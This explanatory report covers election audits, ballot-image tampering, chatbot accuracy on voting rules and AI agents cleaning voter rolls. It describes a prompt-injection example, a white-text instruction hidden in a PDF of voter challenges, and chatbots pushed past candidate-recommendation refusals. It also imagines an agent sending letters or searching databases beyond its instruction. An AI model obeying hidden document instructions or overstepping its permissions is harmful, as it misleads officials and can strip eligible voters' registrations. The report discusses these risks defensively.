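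When a reviewer points at a marginal mark, the screen shows a "confidence percentage." This appears to be the darkness score, since the guide defines a marginal mark as one whose confidence lies between the scanner's two thresholds. A reviewer could easily mistake it for the chance that the voter intended a vote, but a thin, unmistakable X might show only 20%.

The guide does not address whether the labels sway reviewers, and the studies of mark classifiers did not test this. An office could test it by giving two groups of reviewers the same practice ballots, with labels for only one group, and comparing their decisions. In many states, including Colorado, reviewers from different parties decide together. This protects against partisan bias, but it may not help if both reviewers trust the same yellow label.

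The logging is fairly thorough. When a reviewer finishes a ballot, the software adds the reviewer's actions to that ballot's record. The reviewer cannot return to the ballot, but an administrator can reopen it and change the decision. The record keeps both sets of actions, and according to the guide, nobody can alter it. One weakness is that if an administrator discards a session and starts again, unsubmitted decisions and the session's reporting data become inaccessible, although the ballots keep their individual records.

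These logs can show how often people overrule the software. A low rate may mean that the software is accurate, or that reviewers are accepting its labels without much thought. To tell which, an office would need other people to judge a sample of the same marks without seeing the labels.

Trained models could also help reviewers look for fraud. *MarkMatch* (2025) presents a research tool that ranks ballots by how similar their marks look, so auditors can find ballots that one person may have filled in. A match would only be a reason to look further, since someone may lawfully mark ballots for several relatives who need help.

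These screens all depend on the scanned image being genuine. In 2019, Bernhard, Kandula and colleagues showed in *UnclearBallot* that malicious software could move a voter's mark from one candidate to another in the image while leaving the paper unchanged. They ran their program on 181,541 ballot images from Clackamas County, Oregon, and it altered the vote on one ballot measure in 62,400 of them, or 34%, skipping images where the change might show. The measure had passed by five percentage points, so an attacker would have needed to change far fewer images to reverse the result.

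Two of the researchers inspected 1,000 of the altered images and found no visible sign of tampering. A reviewer who saw one on an adjudication screen would probably confirm the false vote, and so would an auditor who, like Maryland's auditors, checked only images. Someone would have to compare the image with the paper ballot to discover the change.

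## Audits that do not depend on the software

Checking every paper ballot against its image would amount to a full hand count. A random sample, often of a few hundred ballots, can give strong evidence with much less work. Auditors who draw the sample properly do not have to trust the scanner, the images or the adjudication screen.

### Software independence

In 2006 Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack proposed software independence as a requirement for voting systems. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) quotes their definition, under which a system qualifies if an unnoticed software error "cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome." The software may still make mistakes, but a mistake that changes the winner must leave evidence that people can find.

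A paperless touchscreen machine can't be audited independently of its software, because if it records a vote for the wrong candidate, nothing else shows what the voter chose. A scanner that reads paper ballots can be, even if its software is poor, since people can count the paper. Voluntary federal guidelines call for new voting systems to be software independent. Louisiana is the only state that still uses voting machines with no paper record, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*.

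Rivest and Wack also defined a stronger version of software independence, in which officials can correct a wrong outcome without holding the election again. Whether they can make that correction depends on the law as well as the paper ballots. Georgia counted every presidential ballot by hand in 2020, but the hand count did not replace the machine totals. According to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*, it is unclear whether an audit there can change an official result.

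The original definition of software independence did not specify what people must trust instead of the software. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adds that the means of detecting an error must be legal and practical. By that standard, paper ballots would be little help in a state that let nobody inspect them.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

Before a risk-limiting audit, officials set a risk limit, which is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe the procedure:

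1. **Secure the paper.** Officials keep the ballots in sealed containers and check that nobody has added, removed or altered any. Without convincing evidence of this, Lindeman and Stark warn, the audit "might be mere theater."
2. **Write a ballot manifest.** This lists how many ballots each container holds, for example 230 in batch 1, 312 in batch 2 and 280 in batch 3.
3. **Choose a random seed in public.** Officials roll dice to produce a long number. They should publish the results under audit first, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the sample.
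4. **Draw the sample.** A published program turns the seed into a list of random numbers, and anyone can run the same program to check the list. In the example above, the number 254 means the 24th ballot in batch 2.
5. **Read the ballots by hand.** People decide what each sampled ballot shows, under rules that officials set beforehand.
6. **Apply the stopping rule.** If the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, the audit ends. Otherwise the auditors draw more ballots, and they may end up counting all of them.

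A 5% risk limit means that if the reported winner actually lost, the audit has at least a 95% chance of reaching a full hand count, which would reveal the real winner. It does not mean that there is a 5% chance the wrong candidate won. An accurate audit cannot change a correct result, though it may take longer than necessary.

If the ballot manifest leaves out some ballots, auditors can never draw them. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) explain in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* that errors in batch sizes can invalidate an audit once they are about as large as the winning margin. Officials therefore have to count the ballots in each batch without relying on the scanner. In the researchers' model, this counting takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states with moderate margins. The researchers propose a faster method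 in which officials weigh or measure the stacks, check the scanner's batch sizes against those estimates, and then count a random selection of batches exactly.

### How many ballots an audit needs

In a ballot-polling audit, auditors look only at which candidate each sampled ballot supports. In BRAVO, the best-known method, they keep a running score that starts at 1. If the reported result is 51% to 49%, each ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 1.02 (0.51 ÷ 0.50), and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.98. With a 5% risk limit, the audit stops when the score reaches 20.

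If the election was really a tie, the score stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the winner really has 51%, the score rises, but slowly, because nearly half the ballots push it back down. With a risk limit of *a*, a margin of *m* and the natural logarithm ln, the audit needs about:

Ballots for polling ≈ 2 ln(1 ÷ *a*) ÷ *m*²

In a ballot comparison audit, auditors check each sampled ballot against the cast vote record, which is the voting system's own reading of that ballot. A matching ballot is much stronger evidence here. One misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, so a false lead of 2% requires errors on at least 1% of the ballots. If that many were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 ballots without finding an error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The standard formula is slightly more cautious:

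Ballots for comparison ≈ 2.08 ln(1 ÷ *a*) ÷ *m*

*Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) explains why the constant is 2.08 rather than 2. If it were exactly 2, the audit would require a full hand count after finding a single ballot that the machine counted for the winner but people read as a vote for the loser.

For a 5% risk limit, the formulas give these approximate sample sizes:

| Margin | Ballot polling | Ballot comparison |
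|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 600 | 62 |
| 5% | 2,400 | 125 |
| 2% | 15,000 | 310 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 620 |
| 0.5% | 240,000 | 1,250 |

Halving the margin doubles the number of ballots auditors must check in a comparison audit and quadruples it in a polling audit. The size of the electorate hardly affects that number. Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California at a 10% risk limit by polling about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots cast.

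Published results support both formulas. For a 20% margin and a 10% risk limit, the polling formula gives 115 ballots, and *DiffSum* (Rivest, 2015) reports an average of about 119 in simulations. Lindeman and Stark's rule for comparison audits at a 10% risk limit is 4.8 ÷ *m*, which is the second formula with 10% as the risk limit.

The formulas assume that the reported result is right, and the comparison formula also assumes that auditors find no errors. At a 2% margin and a 10% risk limit, each sampled ballot that overstates the winner's lead by one vote adds 70 ballots to the minimum of 240. Polling samples vary by chance, so officials who want to finish in one round have to draw more ballots than the average. For Florida's 2016 presidential result, with a margin of 1.24%, BRAVO would have needed 96,608 draws for a 90% chance of finishing in the first round, according to *The ATHENA Class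 of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020). The paper's newer stopping rule would have needed 46,563.

Ballot-comparison audits need far fewer ballots, but auditors have to find the ballot that matches each record. Polling-place scanners drop ballots into a bin in random order to protect privacy, so finding one may mean searching through half a batch. Many offices instead hand count whole batches and compare the subtotals. Fuller and colleagues cite an estimate that a batch audit in Connecticut would take more than 500,000 ballot readings at a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit, against about 1,200 for ballot comparison. The 1,200 figure is higher than the 620 in the table, probably because it allows for a few discrepancies.

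The researchers suggest reversing the search, so that auditors pull a ballot at random, read the identification number the scanner printed on it, and then look up its record. Auditors would also have to test for duplicate numbers, because an attacker could give several ballots the same number and hide false records that match no ballot. At a 1% margin in Connecticut, this method would require 55% fewer ballots than the best polling methods.

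### Recent audits in Georgia and Texas

After the November 2026 election, Georgia's counties hand counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). The audit covered six statewide and 14 congressional contests at a 5% risk limit. State employees started the selection by rolling 20 ten-sided dice, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026).

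Auditors checked about 1.54 million votes, counting a ballot once for each contest audited on it. The hand and machine counts agreed on 99.98% of them, leaving roughly 300 discrepancies. Officials said these were within the expected error for a hand count. That is plausible, but a difference in a batch total doesn't show which ballot caused it or whether the person or the machine was wrong.

Georgia's 2024 presidential audit had a similar result. Of 442 batches, 381 matched the original totals exactly, and the other 61 were within the expected error, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024).

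Auditing whole batches of ballots leads to large counts, but the evidence is not proportionally stronger. In its 2022 audit, Georgia tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) calculated that a method based on individual cards would have needed about 1,300.

Georgia's paper trail can also contain errors that an audit won't detect. In-person voters choose candidates on a touchscreen device, which prints a summary with readable text and a QR code. The scanner counts the QR code, and people audit the text, so a hand count can detect a code that differs from the text. But if a faulty device printed the wrong candidate in both the text and the code, and the voter didn't notice, the audit would confirm the mistake. Lindeman and Stark prefer ballots that voters mark themselves for this reason.

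Texas began its first mandatory risk-limiting audit in November 2026 with a roll of 20 ten-sided dice. One of the contests was the U.S. Senate race, which James Talarico won by 12 percentage points. The dice only decide which ballots people examine, but the activist Joe Oltmann objected that "a dice roll is not an audit" and wanted a full hand count (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). At a 5% risk limit, a ballot-polling audit of a 12-point win would need about 420 ballots on average, although Texas may use a method that requires more.

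Seven states required risk-limiting audits as of August 2026, and 36 required traditional ones, according to MIT Election Lab. A traditional audit usually checks a fixed share of precincts, machines or ballots, however close the contest is. The seven may not include Texas, whose requirement applies to elections held after August 31. Higher counts use broader definitions. Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits* lists 16 states that conduct risk-limiting audits in some form, including audits that the Election Lab classifies as pilots or optional. In a federal survey about 2024, 24% of states said they required a risk-limiting audit, according to EAC's *Errata Note 2024 Policy Survey v2* (2026).

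### Reading the ballot images a second time

Audits use machine learning mainly in software that rereads ballot images. Georgia hired the company Enhanced Voting to do this after its November 2025 election. According to *Ballot Image Audit Report* (Wilson, Musick and colleagues, 2025), the program used optical character recognition to read the text on printed ballots and measured the marks on hand-marked ones. It then compared its reading with the voting system's record of each ballot. County staff looked at any image the program could not read confidently.

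The program processed all 1,581,539 images and sent 1,364 of them to staff. The audit confirmed the winners of all 1,032 contests, including local ones that a risk-limiting audit would rarely cover, and ended with 14 discrepancies. Eleven were on hand-marked ballots, where county reviewers had interpreted the voter's intent differently the second time. Two were on printed ballots with text that nobody could read well enough to compare, and on the remaining ballot the text differed from the vote in the official record.

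Georgia repeated the image audit twice in 2026. The state published the results in Georgia Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026) and in a release that appeared as The Citizen's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026):

| Election | Discrepancies on hand-marked ballots | Discrepancies on printed ballots |
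|---|---:|---:|
| November 2025 | 11 of 16,909 | 3 of 1,564,630 |
| May 2026 primary | 143 of 43,833 | 16 of 2,038,067 |
| June 2026 runoff | 23 of 32,448 | 0 of 1,079,408 |

The audit figures show that software reads printed text more consistently than pen marks. In the 2025 audit, every discrepancy on a hand-marked ballot came from people disagreeing about a mark. Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, concluded that ballot-marking devices are more accurate and more secure than hand-marked ballots. The figures do not establish which method better records what voters wanted, because an image audit cannot detect a wrong name that the device printed and the voter overlooked.

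An image audit can find a single wrong record that a random sample would almost certainly miss. It can also identify the ballot involved, which is useful because, as Mahmood and colleagues note, a risk-limiting audit can show that an outcome is wrong without revealing why. In Hall County in 2025, the program found a printed ballot whose text did not match its electronic record. Officials rescanned the batch of paper ballots and recertified the totals, so this case is not among the 14 discrepancies. Wilson and colleagues say that checking the original ballots was the only way to determine what the ballot contained.

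Auditing ballot images with a second program assumes that counties supply genuine and complete images. Current voting systems do not attach the cryptographic signatures that would let auditors check this. If malicious software altered an image, as in *UnclearBallot*, and changed the electronic record to fit, the second program would read the false vote and report a match. Machine-learning models that classify ballot marks could also make the same mistake as the original scanner.

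Lindeman and Stark describe a 2011 audit in Merced County, California, that used a second software reading of the ballots. The county's voting system could not report how it had read individual ballots, so a graduate student wrote software to interpret images of all 7,120. His program found the same winner for mayor, with a lead of 192 votes instead of the official 194. The auditors published the program's readings, then drew a random sample of 198 paper ballots and found that all of them matched. This confirmed the official winner at a 10% risk limit without requiring anyone to trust the voting system or the student's software.

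### Looking for unusual results

Other software looks for anomalies in the totals. It might predict each precinct's turnout and vote shares from past elections and similar precincts, then flag those whose results differ most from the prediction. This can draw attention to a results file that someone uploaded twice, or a contest with far more blank votes than its neighbors.

Many anomalies have innocent causes. In Toombs County, Georgia, officials mistakenly put a county school bond on ballots in Vidalia, a city with its own school system. They corrected the ballots during early voting and discarded the bond votes already cast there. The final totals were right, but a program that treated the bond as a countywide contest would have flagged them. Some Georgia counties also run elections for cities that extend into a neighboring county, so they count ballots from that county's residents that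 list the city contests but not the statewide ones.

A program that flags precincts whose results differ sharply from its predictions will flag some by chance. If a state has 5,000 precincts and the prediction errors follow a bell curve, flagging results more than three standard deviations from the prediction will produce about 14 flags even if every count is correct. If reporters or losing candidates get the list before anyone has checked it, those 14 precincts may look like evidence of fraud.

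The same program could miss a real attack. If malicious software switched 1% of the votes from one candidate to the other in every precinct, each margin would move by two percentage points. Predictions of precinct margins could easily be off by five points in an ordinary election, so no precinct would stand out. Across the state, the change would look like a small swing in public opinion, but it could reverse a close result.

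Officials can still use anomalies to choose extra ballots to examine. Lindeman and Stark allow auditors to add these "targeted" samples to the random draw. The targeted samples cannot replace the random draw, because the sample-size formulas hold only when every ballot has a known chance of selection. If software alone chose the ballots, the audit would depend on software again, and an attacker who understood the software could put false votes among ballots it would not select. Auditors should therefore report the targeted ballots separately. They need to investigate any errors in those ballots, but finding no errors does not count toward the risk limit. Georgia's audit law does not provide for targeted samples, although counties may audit additional contests.

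### Voters whose ballots never enter the count

Suppose a county reports a result of 51,000 votes to 49,000. Before the election, staff using faulty software removed 3,000 eligible voters from the rolls, and they later rejected 500 ballot envelopes with genuine signatures. A comparison audit of about 310 ballots would probably confirm the result, and so would a perfect hand count of all 100,000. Neither would detect these errors, because the removed voters have no ballots in the boxes and the rejected envelopes are not on the manifest that auditors sample from.

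The audit would correctly show that the winner received more of the counted votes, but it could not show who would have won if the other 3,500 people had been able to vote. For the same reason, even a flawless recount of the 31 disputed seats in West Bengal would not address the petitioners' complaint about removed voters.

Some states check procedures as well as the tally. In a procedural audit, officials review forms, seals and custody records, and some Florida jurisdictions compare the number of ballots with the number of voters recorded as having voted. This comparison can reveal missing or extra ballots, but it can't detect a voter who was wrongly removed from the rolls and never voted, because that person appears in neither number.

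Georgia also audited its voter list in 2026. WSB-TV's *Georgia voter rolls more than 99.9% accurate, 407 potential non-citizens cast ballots* (2026) reports that no more than 0.1% of registration records had problems with identity verification, addresses or citizenship status. That percentage covers doubtful records on the list, not eligible people the state had already removed.

Lara Logan, a former television correspondent, called the Texas audit "worse than useless" and wanted the state to check citizenship and addresses by comparing its voter records with government and private databases. Logan is right that a tally audit does not test eligibility. But her proposal relies on the same kind of matching that wrongly flagged voters in Wisconsin, Texas and Georgia, and it is aimed only at finding people who should not have voted. To find eligible people whom officials excluded, auditors would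 have to sample removed registrations and rejected ballot envelopes as well as counted ballots.

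## Language models in the election office

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents. Election offices use them mostly for writing, so their mistakes usually reach voters as errors in notices or answers. The risk to a voter's registration grows when an office lets a model look up voters or change records.

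### What offices use them for

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI in Action* (2026) describes five uses, based on the experience of election officials:

| Task | What staff gave the tool | What staff checked or found |
|---|---|---|
| A year of social media posts | A date range and deadlines | Some wording was too formal or used incorrect terms |
| Poll worker shifts | A spreadsheet of skills, preferences and constraints | The first schedule needed a more detailed prompt |
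| Turnout forecast | Early voting data from five past primaries | Staff compared predictions with turnout they already knew |
| Meeting minutes | A recording and its transcript | One transcript included inappropriate words nobody had spoken |
| Poll worker training | The office's manual or procedures | Staff had to confirm that the text matched local practice |

The turnout forecast had the strongest check because staff could test the method on past elections. The method relies on the share of early voters who vote on each day. If 8% of them usually vote on the first day and 1,200 people vote that day, the forecast is 15,000 early voters (1,200 ÷ 0.08). But if the first-day share has varied between 6% and 10%, the total could be from 12,000 to 20,000, and an office ordering ballots should plan for the higher number.

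The commission advises offices to record the time they save, but its case studies include no figures. The net saving is the drafting time saved minus the time spent checking the draft, and it could be small for a legal notice.

Vendors also offer tools for catching mistakes. Microsoft (2025) demonstrated one that checks ballot proofs for more than a dozen common errors, including missing candidates and contests on the wrong ballots. If given the correct district boundaries, such a tool might have caught the school bond that Toombs County, Georgia, mistakenly put on ballots in Vidalia.

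### Why officials disagree about the tools

*Video exploring practical AI use*, a webinar summary from AI and Elections, reports that one election director called AI "employee number 10" in her office. Google's Gemini drafted the summary and a person edited it. In a small office, one person may train poll workers, write notices and answer the phone, so a usable first draft is helpful.

Other officials worry about voters relying on chatbots. Kris Warner, West Virginia's secretary of state, told ABC News (*Should you ask AI about voting?*, 2026) that someone who asks about Harrison County without naming the state could get the rules for a different Harrison County. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, wants voters to go to the people who run elections for voting information. David Scanlan of New Hampshire also urges caution, but thinks AI might eventually help officials get information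 to voters quickly.

Lia Merivaki, one of the Georgetown researchers, told the McCourt School of Public Policy that voters who expect a person and get a chatbot may trust the office less. She also cites some evidence that voters distrust information when an office discloses that AI produced it. The Election Assistance Commission nevertheless recommends disclosure, so an office that follows this advice may lose some voters' trust.

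These views conflict less than they seem to, because supporters mostly want drafts for staff, while skeptics mostly worry about answers that go straight to voters. A harder problem is that a one-person office may gain the most from a draft but have nobody else to check it. Such an office could start with tasks where the employee already knows the right answer.

### Public chatbots and an office's own assistant

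A public chatbot answers from what it learned in training and, often, from a web search. An office can instead build an assistant that searches only approved documents and summarizes the relevant passages.

Ohio announced an AI assistant called Eva in November 2025, according to Hoodline's *Ohio introduces Eva the AI election assistant to streamline voting procedures* (2025). Eva serves election officials in all 88 counties and draws only on the state's 524-page election manual and its election calendar. The state's announcement, published in Highland County Press' *LaRose announces today his office has trained and deployed state's first AI-powered...*, describes Eva as extremely accurate in testing but gives no error rate. It also warns officials not to rely on Eva alone. NASS's presentation *EVA* (2026) adds that people must verify Eva's answers and that Eva does not give legal advice.

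Limiting the assistant's sources keeps out old web pages, but the assistant can still pick the wrong passage or leave out an exception. If a court strikes down a rule in the manual, the assistant will keep repeating that rule until someone updates the manual.

Arizona's BallotBot gives voters even less room for error because they can only tap prepared options. "Something else" leads to a phone number and email address. StateScoop's *Arizona secretary of state expands AI chatbot ahead of midterm elections* notes that a tool this limited does not require AI. That is an advantage for a short list of common questions, because staff can check every answer in advance.

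Marion County, Indiana, planned a chatbot based on its own procedures. *AI Voter Help Hub* (Chatfield, 2026) proposed judging it by the accuracy of its answers, feedback from staff and voters, and the drop in phone calls. A drop in calls is a poor measure on its own, since a voter who gets a confident wrong answer also has no reason to call.

### How often chatbots get voting rules wrong

In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) tested Claude, Gemini, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. Election officials and other experts rated more than half of the answers inaccurate, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. Those results are now out of date, and later tests found far fewer errors.

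States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in the fall of 2025, and none in early 2026. The second round covered three states instead of six. Google had also begun answering many election questions with only a list of links, so those answers made no factual claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT's improvement has no such explanation, but ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

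A harder test followed in June 2026. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models 15 practical questions about each of ten states, with web search available. They chose the states partly for recent rule changes and disputes. The table shows how many answers were both accurate and complete:

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
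| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

Overall, 12% of the English answers were outdated or wrong, and another 16% omitted something a voter might need. The researchers asked each question once, so differences of a few points between models could be due to chance. They also reached five of the models through developer connections, which may lack the safeguards in the consumer apps.

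An October 2026 study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products and found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9%, the error could mislead a voter. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, reports error rates of one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in the test, but the nonprofit said it had compared the test answers with Claude's web answers and found them similar.

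Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between zero errors and 12%. States United asked common questions, such as when the primary was. Election staff already know those answers and are more likely to need help with the recently changed rules that de la Fuente and colleagues tested.

### Mistakes in drafts and answers

In 2026, Arizona voters had five calendar days after Election Day to cure a signature mismatch. Every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days in at least one language. For the November 3 election, the correct deadline was Sunday, November 8, but the old limit would have put it on Tuesday, November 10. An office that copied the error into its letters would tell every affected voter that they had two extra days.

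A wrong answer looks just like a right one, so staff have to check each date against the law or the official calendar. It is safer for the model to draft a template with blank date fields, which the Election Assistance Commission lists among its examples, and for staff to fill in the dates. Staff should be especially wary of answers without sources, since only a third of those in the June test were complete.

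Broad requests, such as asking for a draft of a general voter guide, carry an extra risk that the model will leave something out. Utah asks mail voters for four identification digits, but officials can verify a ballot by its signature if the digits are missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, ten of 12 answers mentioned the signature option. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only four of 36 answers mentioned it.

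When asked questions in Spanish, the models often gave the main rule but left out an exception or deadline. Literal translation also blurred the difference between a polling place and a county election office, which could send a voter to the wrong building. These errors appeared in answers to questions, but they could also occur in translations of official documents. Reading the translation alone would not reveal a missing exception, so a fluent reviewer can list every date, condition and place in the English text and check that each one appears in the Spanish.

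### Voter data and hidden instructions

A clerk can paste 200 badly formatted voter addresses into a free chatbot and get back a neat table. The company that runs the chatbot then has the voters' data. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, so the office may not discover this unless it monitors what staff upload.

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission tells offices never to enter voter registration information, Social Security numbers or internal security plans into AI tools, and to assume that anything they enter could become public. In AI and Elections' *Government-Specific AI Tools*, Trevor Timmons, a former technology chief for Colorado's secretary of state, advises against using free versions for nearly all election work. Paid versions usually protect data better, and government versions can add controls over who has access and how long the system keeps records. A clerk could also avoid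 exposing voter data by giving the chatbot two invented addresses, asking for a spreadsheet formula and running it on the office's own computer.

Poll worker scheduling needs similar care because the spreadsheet may list workers' home addresses and the colleagues they cannot work with. Staff can replace names with codes and addresses with general areas before uploading it.

Documents from outside the office can also carry instructions meant for the model. A language model receives the user's request and the document as one stretch of text, and it may follow a sentence in the document as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, an activist could submit a PDF with 300 voter challenges and an instruction, hidden in white type, for any AI system to describe all of them as well supported. The clerk would see a persuasive summary but not the hidden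 instruction.

A summary that reaches the same conclusion about every case is a warning sign. Staff can compare a few cases with the original or convert the file to plain text, which often exposes hidden text. Neither check is certain to catch an attack. Offices are better protected if a tool that reads outside documents has no access to voter records or email, because an attack could then spoil a summary but not change a registration.

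### Agreement with an official's mistake

Chatbots are fairly good at rejecting well-known election myths. In the June test, they refuted 91% of false or misleading claims in English and affirmed about 1%. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said that every chatbot his team tested disputed every conspiracy theory, even under repeated questioning. One in three answers still contained a factual error.

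An official's mistake is likely to be smaller and more local. For example, SAVE flagged 97 voters in Travis County, Texas, as possible noncitizens, but at least 11 of them had already proved their citizenship to the state. If an official had asked a chatbot to "write to the 97 noncitizens on this list," it could have produced a polite, professional letter accusing all 97 of being noncitizens.

The tests of famous myths do not show how models handle such requests. The models did worse on less concrete claims, and five of the six failed, in at least one language, to refute a claim about ballot collection in North Carolina. Staff can reduce the risk by stating what they know, such as "SAVE could not confirm citizenship," and by starting from a letter that a lawyer has approved. They can also ask the question again without the assumption and see whether the answer changes.

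### An agent asked to clean the voter list

In the commission's case studies, a person can review the draft or forecast before acting on it. An agent is a language model connected to other software so it can take actions itself, such as editing a record or sending a notice.

Suppose that in September 2028, a manager in a county with 120,000 registered voters tells an AI agent to "clean the voter list before the election." The instruction could mean correcting street names or canceling registrations, and an agent with a staff member's full access could do both overnight. The federal 90-day restriction on systematic removals would already be in force, although the manager did not mention it.

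A safer agent would sort the work like this:

| What the agent finds | What it may do | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 addresses with inconsistent abbreviations | Standardize them in a separate mailing file | Whether a sample is correct |
| 900 possible missing apartment numbers | List the records | What the original forms show |
| 140 pairs with the same name and birth date | Show which other fields agree | Whether each pair is one person |
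| 2,400 matches to postal change-of-address data | List the matches | Whether to send a federal confirmation notice |
| 60 matches to obituaries | List the matches | Whether an official death record confirms each one |
| 75 records with no citizenship information | Stop and report the number | What the law allows, with a lawyer's advice |

The last row is similar to Merivaki's example of an office that writes to voters with incomplete records to verify their citizenship. An agent could take that step without being told to, since a letter seems a natural way to get missing information.

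The agent should work on a copy of the list without Social Security or driver's license numbers. Its account should not be able to edit, merge or cancel a registration, contact voters, or send the file outside the office. It should have no access to SAVE or commercial databases, because a search that nobody requested could create a new list of suspects. The agent must not be able to approve its own proposals or expand its own access.

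The office needs to build these limits into the agent's account permissions instead of relying on written instructions. In NPR's test of five chatbots, all five at first declined to recommend candidates, but four listed candidates to consider after two or three prompts, which often included a claim that the user was "in a hurry." OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit that response. Even so, a manager in a hurry might tell the agent to "just remove the obvious ones." With a read-only account, the database would reject the command even if the agent issued it.

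Apart from the address abbreviations, people would still have to review the 3,575 items the agent has found, which would take about 179 hours at three minutes each. If the office gives one clerk an "approve all" button, it could repeat what officials described in West Bengal, where officers printed a whole area's notices with one command. The office should release the items in batches that staff have time to check, and log who approved each item.

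## Testing a tool and keeping records others can check

A manager who tells an AI agent to "clean the voter list" has not defined a clean list. If the office judges the work by the number of records removed, every eligible voter removed by mistake counts as progress. A vendor's contract or a clerk's monthly target can create the same incentive to remove records.

### Choosing what to measure

Suppose a county's roll contains 1,000 ineligible entries, and officials try a matching program at two settings:

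| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ineligible entries removed | 900 | 950 |
| Eligible voters removed | 20 | 400 |
| Total records removed | 920 | 1,350 |
| Ineligible entries missed | 100 | 50 |

The loose setting removes 47% more records, but 380 of the 430 additional removals are eligible voters.

Developers can build the same mistake into a trained model by using past removals as examples of ineligible voters. The model then learns to predict whom officials remove. If a citizen lost her registration because she missed a letter, the training data counts her removal as correct.

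The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voter Registration System Guidelines* (2026), draft requirements for the software that holds voter lists, specifies the figures a system must produce for the federal election survey. These figures include counts of confirmation notices, removals and merged records, but not of eligible voters whom an office removed by mistake or later restored. An office also needs to count those voters to know whether a tool works.

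### When a flag justifies a removal

An office can compare the harm from removing an eligible voter, C1, with the harm from leaving an ineligible entry on the roll, C2. Let *p* be the probability that the flag is right.

- Expected cost of removing the entry: (1 − *p*) × C1
- Expected cost of leaving it: *p* × C2

Removal does less expected harm only if:

*p* > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If a wrongful removal is 20 times as harmful as a missed entry, the probability that a flag is correct must be above 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. The threshold is 83% at a ratio of 5 to 1 and 99% at 100 to 1. In the county above, at a ratio of 20 to 1, the strict setting does as much harm as 500 missed entries (20 × 20 + 100), and the loose setting does as much as 8,050 (400 × 20 + 50).

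The rule can also show what an existing policy implies. At least 8% of the people on Wisconsin's 2017 list of suspected movers still lived at their old address, so at most 92% of the flags were correct. Removing everyone on that list would make sense only if a wrongful removal were less than about 12 times as harmful as an outdated entry.

Many programs report a similarity score out of 100, but a score of 95 does not mean that the flag has a 95% chance of being right. *To do or not to do* (2021) explains that the rule needs calibrated probabilities, while many scores only rank cases from weaker to stronger. An office can estimate how often high-scoring flags are right by investigating a random sample of them. If 130 of 200 sampled flags with scores of 95 or more are right, such a flag has about a 65% chance of being right, which is too low for removal at 20 to 1.

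A tool can also perform well on average but badly for one group. Suppose a program flags 900 homeowners and 100 students as having moved, and 99% of those homeowners but only 70% of those students have actually moved. Its overall precision is 96%, which meets the standard, yet 30 of the 100 students are eligible voters. The office should apply the rule to students separately.

An office needs a higher probability threshold for cancelling a registration than for sending a letter, and a higher one for cancelling in October than in January, because the harm from a mistake depends on the action and its timing. However high the probability, the office must still follow the federal notice and waiting period for an unconfirmed move.

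Some tools may not be good enough for removals at any setting. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) tested an early text classifier and found that the best threshold on labeled examples was consistently higher than the one the formula gave. When a false alarm was weighted more than 30 times as heavily as a miss, the best threshold rose to the maximum and the classifier was no longer useful. Voter records are a different problem, but an office could get the same result. If it does, it should use the tool only to find leads.

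### Who decides what a mistake costs

Deciding how many outdated entries must be removed to justify the loss of one eligible voter's registration is a political choice that testing cannot settle. A legislature or public election board should make that choice openly, before anyone knows which voters a threshold would affect. The vendor's job is to report the error rates at several thresholds. Morse and colleagues also leave the balance between the quality of the evidence and the protections for voters to policymakers.

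A partisan board could still choose a ratio that favors its side, and a single number can make a rough judgment look exact. But every threshold implies some ratio, including a vendor's default. If the board publishes its ratio, opponents can dispute it and a court can examine it.

### Running an acceptance test

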